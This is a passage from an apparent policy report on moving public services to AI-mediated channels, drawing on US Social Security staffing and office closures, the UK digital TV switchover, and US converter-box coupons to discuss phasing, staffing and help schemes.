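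Estimates of how many staff the offices lost depend on how staff are counted. The agency's table shows a 5% fall, from 23,845 in fiscal 2024 to 22,652 in April 2026. *Doing Less With Less* (2025), by SOC, a coalition of labour unions, used union data to estimate a loss of more than 13% between March 2024 and August 2025, counting as gone the 1,000 employees lent to the phones. Those employees can't serve visitors in the lobby while they are answering calls. The agency's table does not show how it classified them.

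Bisignano had promised not to close offices. In *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano's vow*, Wagner (2026) reported in July that lawmakers accused the Social Security Administration of turning the public away anyway. Romig and O'Connor describe offices so short of staff that they close to visitors for hours, and sometimes for weeks or months.

### The argument by the end of 2026

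The agency's case grew stronger during 2026. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported in August that its average speed of answer was 0.6 minutes in July and 5.6 minutes for the whole fiscal year, compared with 28 minutes in fiscal 2024. It also reported that no caller had got a busy message in the last six months. The callback rule matters less at July's speed, because the system offers a callback only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes. Most callers in July 2026 probably got through to someone quickly, though nobody can be sure unless the agency publishes its callback numbers.

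The average time to decide an initial disability claim also fell by 40 days from fiscal 2024, and the wait for an appeal hearing fell by 72 days. The agency says productivity rose by 10% in fiscal 2025 and 8% in fiscal 2026. In June, the Social Security Administration (2026) quoted Bisignano saying he had taken over "an agency in turmoil", which had gone through four leaders in five months. By the agency's account, a smaller workforce with better tools serves more people faster.

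Romig and O'Connor work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank that argues for stronger safety-net programmes. They accept that waits on the 800 number fell, but argue that the agency moved the shortage to less visible places. It lost about 7,500 employees between January 2025 and January 2026, which left it with its lowest staffing since 1967. It hired fewer than 100 people in 2025, and many of the staff it reassigned had never served the public and received only a few hours of training. The number of people waiting for a disability hearing grew by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026.

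The later figures support parts of each case. The backlog of 6 million pieces of work that critics pointed to at the agency's processing centres had fallen to 4.9 million by April 2026. The agency had also cut the backlog of initial disability claims from nearly 1.3 million to 853,000 by that month, but it rose to 884,000 in July and 911,000 by the end of the fiscal year. The agency had 48,430 permanent full-time staff in April, 15% fewer than in fiscal 2024. It was still moving people to the phones in December, when Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reported that hundreds of employees faced a compulsory move tied to its call centre's work.

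None of these figures shows who failed to get a benefit. A shrinking queue of claims can mean faster decisions or fewer people applying, and the agency does not publish how many eligible people never reached the queue. This lack of data mattered in court. *SSA sheds 7,000 jobs as court rejects disability access challenge* (Santiago, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a court rejected a lawsuit over disabled people's access to the agency, and that the complaint contained no statistical evidence that the changes hit them harder. Monthly call totals could not have supplied that evidence, because a log of abandoned calls does not identify which callers were disabled.

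### What earlier office closings did to disability claims

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied an earlier loss of this kind at the same agency, the closing of 118 field offices after 2000. Field offices help people file for disability benefits and check applicants' work history or income, while state offices make the medical decision. A closing therefore made it harder to apply without changing who decided the claim or the medical standard.

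Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose nearest office would close more than two years later. Comparing them with areas that kept an office would have been misleading, because the agency tended to close offices in areas with smaller populations and fewer applications. Among the areas that lost an office, nothing the researchers could observe consistently predicted which would lose theirs first. Applications in the two groups had followed parallel paths in the three years before a closing, and population and unemployment did not change abruptly when the office shut. The difference between the groups after a closing is therefore a good estimate of its effect.

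Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. Both falls lasted at least two years, so people were not just applying later. In a typical postcode area, each closing led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards a quarter, so nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with a little over half of applications in the comparison areas. The closings mostly put off people with good claims, which weakens the argument that awkward application procedures are useful because they put off people with weak ones.

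Applications fell most, by 34%, among people with moderately severe conditions, whom Deshpande and Li defined as those the agency refused at first and approved on appeal. The fall was 3% among people with the most severe conditions and 5% among those the agency never approved. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. The fall was 11% among people who had earned under $5,000 a year before applying and 4% among those who had earned over $25,000.

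Having an online form may also have made a difference. Applications for disability insurance, which workers with enough contributions could file online, fell by 7%. Adult applications for the means-tested disability benefit, which had no online form during the study, fell by 14%. The two groups also differ in income and education, so the form explains at most part of the gap. Online applications rose by about 14% after an office closed, but only about 7% of applicants in the comparison areas filed online, so the increase replaced few of the claims that people no longer made in person or by phone.

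A closing added about 10 minutes to the drive to the nearest office and 37 minutes to the journey by public transport. It also made the remaining offices busier. Walk-in waits rose by 36%, or nearly five minutes, and the number of applications that took an office more than 40 days to process rose by 70%. Using a statistical method that separates overlapping causes, Deshpande and Li attributed 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, 4% to extra driving distance and 42% to other burdens of switching offices. Their explanation for the larger effect of congestion is that more people contacted their local office by phone than in person, and congestion delays callers as well as visitors, while distance affects only visitors.

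The clearest evidence for congestion comes from areas whose nearest office stayed open but was close to one that had shut. Applications there fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%. Nobody in these areas had to travel further, but their office had taken on the closed office's work, and often some of its staff. The agency generally let employees transfer, so most of the saving from a closing was rent.

Deshpande and Li put the social cost of the closings at 5.4 times the benefit, a net loss of $1.2 billion. That result depends on the government's standard of who deserves help. If only the most severely disabled people deserve it, the benefit of the closings exceeds the cost, because most of them applied anyway and the government saved money on everyone else.

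Two studies found that office closures also reduced take-up of other benefits. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, found that take-up of food assistance in one US state fell by 7–9% in the two years after a local office closed. The fall was mostly in urban areas, where the next office is usually closer, which also suggests that distance is not the main obstacle. Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, found that closures cut local welfare caseloads by 11.5%, but disability caseloads by only 1.6%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Closures evidently do not reduce disability claims everywhere as much as Deshpande and Li found.

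All 118 closings in the US study happened before the new phone platform. A good automated service could now take some of the pressure off crowded offices, as the agency's shorter phone waits in 2026 suggest. But the 2025 cuts removed staff from the agency, whereas most earlier closings moved them to nearby offices.

### How a channel closes while its doors stay open

Both cases depend on the balance between incoming work and the staff time available to do it. A department that introduces an AI-mediated service expects less work and cuts staff to match. It can easily cut too many, even when the new service performs as promised.

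Suppose a phone line takes 100 calls an hour, averaging 10 minutes each, and the department has just enough staff to handle those 1,000 minutes of work. A chatbot then takes over the 20 simplest calls, which averaged 4 minutes each. The remaining 80 calls average 11.5 minutes, so staff still have 920 minutes of work. If the department cuts staff by 20% to match the fall in calls, it has 800 minutes of staff time and can answer only about 70 of the 80 calls.

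The phone log will make the problem hard to read. If half of the callers who get no answer try again, the log shows more calls than there are callers. Writing A for the calls logged each hour,

A = 80 + ½ (A − 70)

so A = 90. The log shows 90 calls an hour, of which 70 get an answer and 20 do not. Of those 20, ten redial and ten give up for good. A manager who sees 90 calls where there used to be 100 may conclude that the chatbot has taken only half the calls it promised, when it has taken all of them and the staff cut is losing ten callers an hour.

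Service gets worse well before a line runs out of staff time. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one official and callers arriving at random, the average wait is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of the time the official is busy. At 90% busy the wait is 9 times the length of a call. Cut staff time by 5%, with the same number of callers, and the official is busy 94.7% of the time and the wait is 18 times the length of a call. A small cut has doubled the wait. A large call centre shares its queue among thousands of officials, so its waits are far shorter, but they climb in the same steep way as it nears its limit. The effect also runs in reverse, which may be why 24% more staff on the 800 number in July 2025 came with a 44% fall in the published answer time.

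A field office with a handful of staff is closer to the one-official model and has less room to absorb an absence, so using its staff as extra help on a phone line is risky. The national average improves, but the damage spreads across more than a thousand offices, each of which looks only slightly busier.

People who drop out of such a queue may need the service as much as those who stay. In Deshpande and Li's study, people with little education and low earnings gave up most often, and most of those who gave up had valid claims. They were stranded in the sense defined at the start, some while their own local office was still open.

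A department should cut staff only after the work has fallen, and should measure that work in minutes instead of calls. It should also count callers who gave up, because they are part of the demand. At the Social Security Administration, staff left first. Office visits barely fell, although the agency had planned for a drop, and managers moved the remaining employees to wherever the queue was most visible.

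If too many staff leave, replacing them takes much longer than losing them did. More than 3,500 employees left the agency in the first 100 days of the new administration. Romig and O'Connor estimate that training a new claims representative takes about two years.

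## Which services, places and people should move first

Even a department with enough staff to run both the old and new channels has to decide who uses the new service first. It can phase the move by place, type of user or task, and that choice determines what it will have learned before it has to close an older channel.

When a department moves one place at a time, everyone in that place moves together, including people who would never have volunteered. The department can send its helpers to a few towns and compare those towns with others that have not moved yet. But a service that works well in a small town may work badly in a city.

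Moving by type of user lets the department choose who bears the early risk. It might start with people who already have online accounts, or with new claimants, who have no old routine to give up. The results will then show only how the change works for the people who have moved. The department also has to know which type each person belongs to, and its records rarely show who relies on a relative for help.

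When a department moves one task at a time, everyone with the same question, such as when an office opens, goes to the AI system, and officials handle everything else. The department quickly learns whether the system can do the task. But the system can do well on average and still fail a particular group. People also don't always need help with just one task, and someone who asks when the office opens may be asking because her payment has stopped.

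### How the UK switched off analogue television

Between 2007 and 2012 the UK replaced analogue television with digital, one group of transmitters at a time. Homes without digital equipment lost television when their local transmitter switched. The National Audit Office's *Preparations for Digital Switchover* (2008) explains the phasing. Engineers had to convert 1,154 sites, and a single national date would have meant waiting until they had finished them all. A new digital signal could also interfere with analogue reception in the next region or a neighbouring country, which limited the order of the work. The United States chose one national date and had to postpone it, a contrast that Digital UK, the broadcasters' company running the British programme, drew in TechRadar's *Digital UK*.

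Engineering constrained the order in which areas could switch, but the planners still began with small ones. The yearly totals below come from *The UK's switch to digital TV* (Pumfrey, 2017), a presentation by the programme's former director.

| Step | Homes | Share of homes switched by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, October to November 2007 | 25,000 | 0.1% |
| Selkirk transmitter, Scottish Borders, November 2008 | 52,000 | 0.3% |
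| 2009 | 4.8 million | 18% |
| 2010 | 2.3 million | 27% |
| 2011 | 10.5 million | 66% |
| 2012 | 9.1 million | 100% |

In the UK's switch to digital television, engineers had converted about a third of the transmitters by July 2010 but reached only a fifth of households, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *Digital switchover going well* (2010). London, the largest group with nearly five million homes, did not switch until April 2012 (*Largest digital TV switchover takes place*).

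### What the first area taught

Planners already knew that some viewers would need a person to help them. The UK culture department's *Equality Impact Assessment Digital Switchover* (2008) describes a trial in the Welsh village of Ferryside in 2004 and 2005. In that trial, 35% of people over 65 needed help to install the equipment, and 43% of those who were disabled or aged 75 or over did not consider trying.

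Copeland, the part of north-west England that includes Whitehaven, switched to digital television a year before anywhere else in the UK. Engineers turned off one analogue channel, BBC Two, on 17 October 2007 and the others on 14 November. A household that had done nothing therefore lost one channel and had four weeks to act before it lost the rest.

Many households converted late. The trade magazine Broadcast reported that the share of homes with digital television rose from 78% to 92% in the last week before the first stage, and that about 2,000 homes lost BBC Two. Digital UK's own research found that 97% of homes were ready on the day, which would leave about 750 that were not. That figure comes from a consultancy's summary of Digital UK's evaluation, circulated by Farber (2008) in *Status of digital switchover in the United Kingdom*. Whichever figure is right, the warning worked, because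 the National Audit Office found that over 99% of households had converted at least one set before the last analogue signals went off.

Nearly half of the households interviewed would have preferred one switchover stage instead of two, although older people were more likely to want both. Digital UK kept both stages for the rest of the country (Christie 2008, *First digital switchover under way*) but shortened the gap between them. The gap was two weeks at Selkirk, four weeks at many transmitters in 2009, and two weeks almost everywhere from mid-2010. Following the most common preference would have removed a safeguard that suited the people most likely to need it.

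Because Whitehaven went first, it had to rely on protections that were still unfinished. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2007), the official record of a House of Lords debate that March, describes "Whitehaven amendments" meant to give the town the same right as later areas to the help scheme for older and disabled viewers. The law letting the scheme use government records to find those people passed only in June, and the BBC hired a contractor for Copeland in July, three months before the first channel was switched off.

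Digital UK also found problems it had not planned for. A housing association had added £24 a year to its tenants' service charge for a new shared aerial system, and some tenants felt it had not consulted them properly. Other viewers were disappointed to get about 20 channels when most of the country would get 40. According to the Communications Consumer Panel's *Background Briefing Digital Switchover* (2009), Digital UK responded by drawing up a model for landlords to use when consulting tenants and promising to tell later areas how many channels to expect.

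### Why Copeland might have misled

The National Audit Office warned that Copeland might not be representative. The area was small, and its analogue reception was so poor that unusually many homes already had satellite television, which did not depend on the local transmitter. A trouble-free switch there was therefore weak evidence about regions where most people used an aerial.

Take-up of the help scheme is one way to check how well Copeland predicted the national picture. In Copeland, 28% of eligible people took the help, while the national budget assumed 65%. By February 2010, with 4.8 million homes switched, average take-up was 18%, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *How is digital switchover going?* (2010). Copeland's many satellite dishes therefore don't explain the shortfall against the budget, and its figure, if anything, overstated national demand.

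It was a poorer guide to technical faults. When the Selkirk transmitter switched in November 2008, some set-top boxes needed a software update to work with the new digital signal, and other viewers had to retune their equipment. Many homes could not receive digital television through an aerial until the day of the switch, so people put off buying equipment and then crowded into the shops. A shop owner in Galashiels called it "madness and mayhem" in TV Technology's *DTV Transition Brings 'Madness and Mayhem' in England*. Some people who had moved to digital early found that their older boxes stopped working.

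A survey in Copeland could easily have missed faults like these. Digital UK's evaluation drew on interviews with 200 households. If a fault affects one home in 200, the chance that none of the 200 households has it is

(1 − 1/200)^200 = 37%

Such a fault would have affected about 125 homes in Copeland, but more than 130,000 nationwide.

The planners also left too little time to apply what they learned from the first areas to switch. They issued the tender for the national help contract in November 2007, the month Copeland finished switching, and chose a preferred bidder in February 2008. Digital UK published its evaluation of Copeland that April. The National Audit Office had suggested hiring a separate contractor for the Borders, so that the main contract could draw on more experience. The government departments in charge replied that the BBC had already passed the main operational lessons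 to bidders and that a separate contract would be poor value. In June 2008 the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Eighth Report* urged the departments to review the scheme on evidence from the Borders, and change it if necessary, before Granada switched in late 2009.

People worried about Granada because one transmitter served three million homes, including those in Manchester and Liverpool. Twelve other main transmitters began switching after Selkirk and before Granada, so the step up from the Borders was less abrupt than it looked. Granada completed its switch on 2 December 2009, as planned.

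### The final results

The last analogue signals went off in Northern Ireland on 24 October 2012. A government press release, *On time and under budget, an all-digital UK* (2012), reported that digital coverage through an aerial had reached 98.5% of the population and that the help scheme had assisted more than 1.3 million people. Pumfrey puts total spending at £1,126 million against a budget of £1,460 million.

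Pumfrey also gives adoption of digital television as 100%, which is close to true by definition, since a home without it no longer had broadcast television to count. The programme's success criteria covered people who asked for help and people who chose to convert, so a person who did neither and was left with a blank screen did not count against the programme. The Communications Consumer Panel's *Digital Switchover in the Scottish Borders* (2009) mentions anecdotal reports that health visitors had found a small number of such people at home after the Selkirk switch. The programme was a success by any ordinary standard, but nobody seems to have published a national figure for how many people it stranded.

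### Easy cases first or hard cases first

Each television transmitter served both the viewers who would find the switch to digital easy and those who would find it hard, so planners did not have to choose which group to move first. But two thirds of households already had digital television when the government confirmed the timetable in 2005, and 85% had it by late 2007, so the closing dates mainly affected those who had held back. An AI-mediated service will usually also start with the people who like it, and a department can follow that order or deliberately choose a different one.

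When the easy cases move first, staff learn on simple work, most faults do little damage, and early success keeps the support of ministers and employees. Each caller who moves also frees some of an official's time for someone who needs it, but the simplest calls are also the shortest, so the share of time freed is smaller than the share of calls moved. UK telecoms companies took this approach when they moved unused landlines before those of telecare users, as did the government when it moved most tax credit claimants to Universal Credit before people on the main sickness benefit.

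Early results then look too good. Suppose 100,000 people use a service, and the department moves them in order of how easy they find it. (The figures are for illustration.)

| Group, in order of moving | People | Succeed with the new service | Success rate so far | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident users | 60,000 | 98% | 98% | 1,200 |
| Users with some difficulty | 30,000 | 85% | 94% | 5,700 |
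| Users with great difficulty | 10,000 | 50% | 89% | 10,700 |

A planner who applies the first group's 98% success rate to everyone would expect 2,000 failures, less than a fifth of the true total. Even the final overall rate of 89% doesn't show that half the people in one group failed. The department should therefore report each group's rate separately and never rely on the running average.

The timing makes this worse, because a department is likely to commit to staff numbers and a closing date for the older channel based on the early groups' results. It also has an incentive to believe the good figures, since most of the saving depends on that closure.

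Starting with the hard cases exposes design faults while they can still be fixed. If the service works for someone who is hard of hearing and has a complicated claim, it will probably work for most other people, although a system that explains everything slowly may annoy those who want a quick answer. But starting there also means testing the service on the people with the most to lose. A claimant without savings cannot cope with a month's delay, and the US office closings showed that people with valid claims give up when claiming gets harder.

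Whether that objection is decisive depends on how well the older channel still works. While a staffed phone line answers promptly, a vulnerable caller may lose perhaps an hour to a failure and feel some frustration. After the department has cut the line's staff, the same caller can lose the benefit. Hard cases can reasonably move early while both channels are running, provided the department has not begun to shrink the older one.

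### A small early group with plenty of help

A department can get most of what each side wants by moving easy cases in volume while inviting a small group of people with hard cases to use the service with close support. It might invite 100 people who are deaf or hard of hearing, 100 who need an interpreter, and 100 whose last claim took several calls to settle. A helper would sit with each person or stay on the line. An official would also handle each case in the usual way, and only the official's decision would count, so nobody would lose money if the AI system got it wrong.

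The helper notes where each person got stuck and how many minutes of help they needed. The department then fixes what it can and gives the next group less help, because results achieved with a helper present don't show that people could manage alone. The department can also use the minutes to estimate staffing. If the last 10,000 people each need 50 minutes of help, that comes to about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for six officials, which might well be cheaper than more rounds of redesign.

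Relying on volunteers would bias the group, because the people who step forward are the easiest of the hard cases. Inviting people at random, and recording who refuses and why, reduces this bias but does not remove it. The group is also too small to reveal rare faults reliably. With 300 people, a fault that affects one user in 200 has a 22% chance of going unseen, and one that affects one in 1,000 has a 74% chance. Rare faults are more likely to show up among the easy cases, because those users are far more numerous, unless the fault affects only people like those in the small group.

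### Ordering tasks for an AI system

Television offered only one task, which was to receive a picture. A benefits agency handles hundreds, and an error rate that is tolerable in one would be a scandal in another. Four things separate them: how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, whether the user would notice, and whether an official checks the result before it takes effect. A rough formula for the average loss per case is

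e × (1 − c) × L

where e is the share of cases the system gets wrong, c is the chance that the user or an official catches the error in time, and L is the loss that remains after the department has put right what it can.

Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases. A wrong opening time might waste a £20 journey, and nobody catches the error before the user reaches the locked door, so the average loss per case is £1. Wrongly ending a disability benefit might cost the claimant £6,000 in missed rent, debt and worse health, even after a successful appeal. If officials catch half of these errors in time, the average loss is £150. To reduce that to £1, the system would have to be wrong in no more than one case in 3,000. These amounts are invented, and a fair test would subtract the losses officials cause by their own mistakes, but no plausible amounts would make the average loss from wrong opening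 times the larger of the two.

| Order | Task | Harm from an error | Can the department undo it? | Would the user notice? | Does an official check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening hours | A wasted trip | Mostly, by serving the person another day | Yes, on arrival | No |
| 2 | Change of address | Lost letters, then missed deadlines | The record, yes; a missed deadline, not always | Often not for weeks | Rarely |
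| 3 | Benefit claim | Weeks without income, or a debt if overpaid | Partly, with back payments | A refusal, yes; an underpayment, often not | Yes, before the decision |
| 4 | Disability reassessment | Loss of an income the person already lives on | Slowly, through an appeal | The cut, yes; the mistake behind it, often not | Yes, but the check may be weak |

Questions about opening hours should move to AI first because the information is public, the answers are short and the department can test them all in an afternoon. A wrong answer does little harm, though a wasted trip to an office can take hours. The system should also ask whether the caller needs anything else, since a person whose payment has stopped may start by asking when the office is open.

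A change of address looks just as trivial but is riskier. If the system mishears a house number, the next letter goes to a stranger, and the claimant does not know it was sent. A fraudster could also redirect someone else's post. This task comes second because simple checks remove most of the risk. The system reads the address back, and the department sends a confirmation to both the old and new addresses before it changes anything else.

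Benefit claims should follow only when the first two tasks work reliably for the small supported group as well as for everyone else. The official's check can miss errors here, because if the system fails to ask whether the claimant cares for a disabled child, the form will still look complete. The claimant should get a plain copy of what the system recorded, with a simple way to correct it. The department should also treat the first contact as the date of the claim, so that a person who abandons the AI system and phones a week later does not lose a week's money.

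Disability reassessment should move last. Claimants do not ask to be reassessed, and their benefit can only stay the same or fall. Weighing the evidence takes judgement, many conditions vary from day to day, and some make it hard for people to describe them. Requiring an official's approval may be a weak check, because an official with 40 draft decisions to clear before lunch may approve most of them unread. The department could start by letting the system identify cases in which the benefit should clearly continue, since this puts no one's payment at risk. Officials would still make every decision to reduce or stop a payment themselves, using the original evidence.

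For each of the riskier tasks, the department also has to choose where to start. Unlike television engineers, it doesn't have to worry about interference between areas, because an AI system in one town does not affect the phone line in the next. It can start in several contrasting areas, including a rural one and one where many people speak little English, rather than in a single convenient area as the switchover did. If it draws lots to decide which suitable areas go first, it can compare them fairly with the later ones.

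### Repeating a step when the model changes

Belfast received much the same kind of digital television signal in 2012 as Copeland did in 2007. An AI service, however, may run on a different model by the time its last users move to it, so the evidence from the first group would be about a system that no longer exists. GOV.UK Chat, for example, changed models between its early trials and its launch.

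A better model can still make things worse for some people. Suppose the old model gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 600 wrong. If the old model got 300 of those 600 right, 300 people now get a wrong answer instead of a correct one, even though total errors have fallen by 40%. Those people may have something in common, such as an accent the new system recognises less accurately or a rare kind of tenancy. The new model may also hand callers to officials less often, which tests of its answers would not show. The Selkirk set-top boxes are a modest precedent, since they worked until the signal changed.

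How much testing to repeat when the model changes depends on the task. For opening hours, the department can put the same questions to the new model and compare the answers, which takes minutes. For benefit claims, it should keep the old model running, send the new one a small share of cases, and invite a new group of people with hard cases to try it with support before expanding its use. Changes to the voice software, the instructions the department gives the model, or the benefit rules can have the same effect as a new model, so they need the same checks.

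Phasing does not work if the supplier can replace the model without telling anyone. The department's contract therefore needs to guarantee notice of changes and access to the old version for long enough to repeat the step. If each step takes six months and the supplier withdraws models after four, no step can finish on the model it started with, and the department has to shorten the steps or negotiate longer access before it moves anyone who depends on the result.

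## Paying for the move and helping people make it

Once a department knows who still uses an older channel and why, it has to decide what to pay for. Governments have four main tools, and each removes a different barrier.

| Instrument | Barrier it removes | Whom it leaves behind | Example from earlier changeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or vouchers | The price of equipment or a connection | People who cannot choose, install or use what they buy | US coupons for television converter boxes |
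| Equipment supplied and installed | The price, and the work of choosing and connecting it | People outside the eligible group, or who need help again later | The UK television Help Scheme |
| Practical help in person | Lack of skill, confidence or anyone to ask | People who cannot afford the equipment | Charity volunteers in the UK and US |
| Higher charges for staying | Habit, or having no reason to move | People who cannot move, who just pay more | Price rises on old UK landlines |

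Public services are usually free, so a department rarely raises the price of an older channel. It can still discourage people from using one by letting queues grow, but that would drive away people with valid claims, as the US office closings did. A department should deal with the other barriers before it does either.

A subsidy also goes to people who would have moved without it, and to people who take it and still cannot move. If a department spends s on each recipient, and a share a of recipients move only because of the subsidy, each extra person moved costs

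s / a

If one in five recipients of a £50 voucher switches channels because of it, each extra switch costs £250. Much of the argument about subsidies concerns how to raise that share without shutting out people who need the money.

### The UK Help Scheme

The UK set aside £603 million from the television licence fee, which funds the BBC, to help people switch to digital television. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Eighth Report* describes a scheme meant mainly to provide practical help. People qualified if they were 75 or over, received certain disability allowances, or were registered as blind or partially sighted. An approved installer fitted the equipment and upgraded the aerial if necessary. People on pension credit or income-related benefits paid nothing, and everyone else who qualified paid £40.

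About 7 million households qualified, but by 2008 only about half that many households in the whole country, eligible or not, still lacked digital television. The government had expected 42% of people aged 75 or over to have it already, but 55% did. This partly explains why take-up in Copeland fell so far short of the budget.

Of the 9,500 eligible homes, 28% used the scheme. Government officials argued that the £40 charge was not to blame for the low take-up, because only 2% of those who explained their refusal mentioned cost. But 1,840 people gave a reason, so that 2% is about 37 people. About 5,000 of the roughly 6,800 homes that did not use the scheme never explained why. The BBC's own research in Copeland found that many people saw the scheme as an expensive way of going digital. The government could have tested whether the charge put people off by charging £40 in some streets and nothing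 in others.

Nobody running the scheme had much reason to pursue people who had not replied. The government set no target for take-up and paid only for help delivered, so it saved money whenever someone did not take up the help. The scheme's chief executive had an incentive to satisfy customers but none to find more of them. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that they welcomed help from friends and family, which is sensible because it costs nothing. But the government had no arrangements to monitor the scheme's outcomes, so it could not tell whether a household had received help from family or had never opened the letter. The BBC identified its communication with eligible people as the weakest part of the Copeland scheme and concluded that it needed charities to reach those who did not respond.

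By the end, the scheme had helped 1.3 million people and spent £340 million, according to Pumfrey. The number helped equals a little under a fifth of the 7 million eligible households, though this compares people with households. About £260 million was left over, more than three quarters of the saving that let the government call the whole switchover under budget.

The scheme spent about £260 on each person it helped, about double the planned cost. The budget assumed 65% take-up, which would have meant helping about 4.5 million homes for £603 million, or roughly £130 each. Some costs, such as writing to everyone eligible and running a national contractor, hardly fall when fewer people accept, and the people who did accept may have needed more help. A department planning a help scheme for a small group should expect a high unit cost and not treat it as a sign of waste.

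### Whom the eligibility rules missed

Age and receipt of disability benefits are convenient eligibility tests because both are already in government records, so the scheme's staff could write to people directly. However, no record shows who has nobody to ask for help.

The Ofcom Consumer Panel, which advised the regulator, had argued since 2004 that planners were giving too little weight to social isolation. For its study *Going digital* (2007), researchers interviewed 20 people who had recently switched to digital television and followed 41 more as they switched. The researchers described one group as "technically unsupported", meaning people of any age who knew little about technology and had no one to turn to. They learned to use the equipment about as easily as others but were stuck when something went wrong. Many bought pay television because it came with an engineer and a number to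 ring.

A 68-year-old widower with no disability benefit and no family nearby therefore qualified for nothing, while a 76-year-old retired engineer who had owned a satellite dish for years could have a second set converted for £40. The rules also gave no help on grounds of language, although the National Audit Office had found that ethnic minority and non-English-speaking groups understood the switchover much less well than other people. A disabled person who had never claimed an allowance didn't appear in the records.

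The Berlin region, which had switched off its analogue TV signal by 2003, found some of these people. Stirling's paper for Ofcom, *Vulnerable consumers in switchover*, reports that about 160,000 households there relied on an aerial for their main set. Welfare offices gave 6,000 people vouchers for a converter box, and fewer than 5% of them needed help installing it. Care workers then told a charity scheme about 90 more people who could not afford to convert or were physically unable to. Some had been too proud to ask the welfare office, though they would probably have qualified. A dealer brought each of the 90 a box and fitted it in a single visit.

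A voucher scheme run from welfare records would have missed all ninety of these people. Letting a nurse or librarian refer someone, with no test of age or benefits, would cost a department little if the numbers stay that small. Referrals reach only people who see a nurse or librarian, so they would supplement letters and records.

The UK made some use of the same idea. According to Pumfrey, a charity consortium advised 580,000 people through 12,686 staff and volunteers, and the advice was open to people under 75. Advice was less useful to people who could not pull a television away from the wall. In the Ofcom Consumer Panel study, every participant over 75 or with a physical or cognitive impairment needed someone else to connect a digital box.

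### American coupons

The United States offered every household a small subsidy and left people to install the equipment themselves. Congress set 17 February 2009 as the last day of analogue broadcasting by full-power stations and provided $1.5 billion for a coupon programme run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. From 1 January 2008, any household could request two $40 coupons towards converter boxes, which cost between $40 and $70.

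NTIA's final report, *Outside the Box* (2010), explains why the coupon programme had so few conditions. The agency first proposed giving coupons only to homes that relied on an antenna, but nobody had a list of them. Estimates of how many homes were unprepared ranged from 11 million to 21 million. An income test would have delayed the coupons, and a system to check incomes was not worth building for such a short programme. The agency did reserve some money for the neediest. Once it had committed $890 million, applicants had to certify that they had no cable, satellite or other pay television, though nobody could check this either.

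Wilmington, North Carolina, switched early as a trial, on 8 September 2008. The FCC, the communications regulator, told senators that a survey before the switch had found that 97% of residents knew about it. The Benton Institute's *FCC Report on Wilmington DTV Transition* gives the regulator's estimate that nearly 14,000 of the area's 180,000 television households relied on an antenna. But more than 17,000 local households said they did when they requested coupons, according to NTIA's *Wilmington, N.C., on Track for Sept. 8 Digital Television Transition* (2008). Either the estimate was too low or thousands of applicants filled in the form wrongly.

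The regulator received 1,828 calls in the first week. TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Updates Congress on Wilmington Analog Shutdown* reports that only 91 of the callers had not known the switch was coming. CBS News reported that slightly more than half could not tune in one or more channels. Another 329 calls concerned converter boxes. TV Technology's *One percent of Wilmington households sought help following transition* reports that the regulator's staff fixed 80% of those problems, often by having the viewer rescan for channels.

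Lewis Felton, an older viewer who lived in the countryside, told Michigan Public (2008) that he had used his coupons months earlier. His bedroom set worked, but a few days before the switch he had pressed the wrong button on a remote control and lost the picture on his kitchen set. He had all the money and information the programme could offer, but he still needed someone to look at the remote.

The number of calls was about 13% of the estimated number of antenna-only homes. This is only a rough guide to how many had trouble, because some callers probably had cable on their main set and an old set without it, and some people with a blank screen never called.

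### How the money ran out

That same month, GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in *Digital Television Transition* (2008) that requests would surge as the date approached and that NTIA had no specific plan for the surge. In *Digital Television Transition*, Goldstein (2008) told a Senate committee, using figures to the end of August, that 35% of households had at least one set at risk but only 13% had requested coupons. Of the coupons issued, 39% had been used to buy a box and 31% had expired unused. Coupons lasted only 90 days, and NTIA could not replace them.

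The auditors also found that by June, 20% of households in mainly Hispanic areas had requested coupons, twice the national rate, but had redeemed only 19% of them, against 28% nationally. GAO concluded that these households were less likely to use their coupons, but only 4% of the coupons had expired. Three quarters were still valid, and many may have arrived too recently to have been used. The evidence is clearer for areas with many older people, where households requested fewer coupons than average and let 21% of them expire, compared with 13% nationally.

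Outreach had little visible effect on coupon requests. In the 45 areas the government had picked out because more homes there were likely to need a box, 8.8% of households had asked for coupons, compared with 9.4% elsewhere. NTIA regarded the similar rates as a success, but that is hard to accept if those areas had greater need.

In October 2008 NTIA was processing about 3.2 million coupon requests a month, according to its *Final Phase Plan for Distributing TV Converter Box Coupons* (2008). In November and December, after a campaign urging people to apply early, requests nearly doubled to about 6 million a month. On 4 January 2009 NTIA began putting new applicants on a waiting list because the programme had reached its $1.34 billion ceiling (NTIA, 2009). By 21 January the list held 2.5 million coupons for 1.4 million households. Half of these households relied on an antenna, and Benton Institute's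 *DTV Coupon Wait-List Tops 2.5 Million* (2009) reports that NTIA conceded they could not get boxes by 17 February.

The programme reached its ceiling with much of its money unspent because each coupon it issued reserved $40 for 90 days, whether or not anyone used it. The ceiling of $1.34 billion covered 33.5 million coupons, either redeemed or still valid. Over its whole life, the programme issued coupons in response to requests for 64.1 million, and people redeemed almost 35 million, worth just under $1.4 billion. The original money would have paid for nearly all the coupons people used. A department that gives out vouchers could avoid this problem by issuing more than it has money for, based on the redemption rate so far, as airlines do with seats. It would need permission to overspend a little in case people redeemed more than it expected.

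### The delay, and who was still unready

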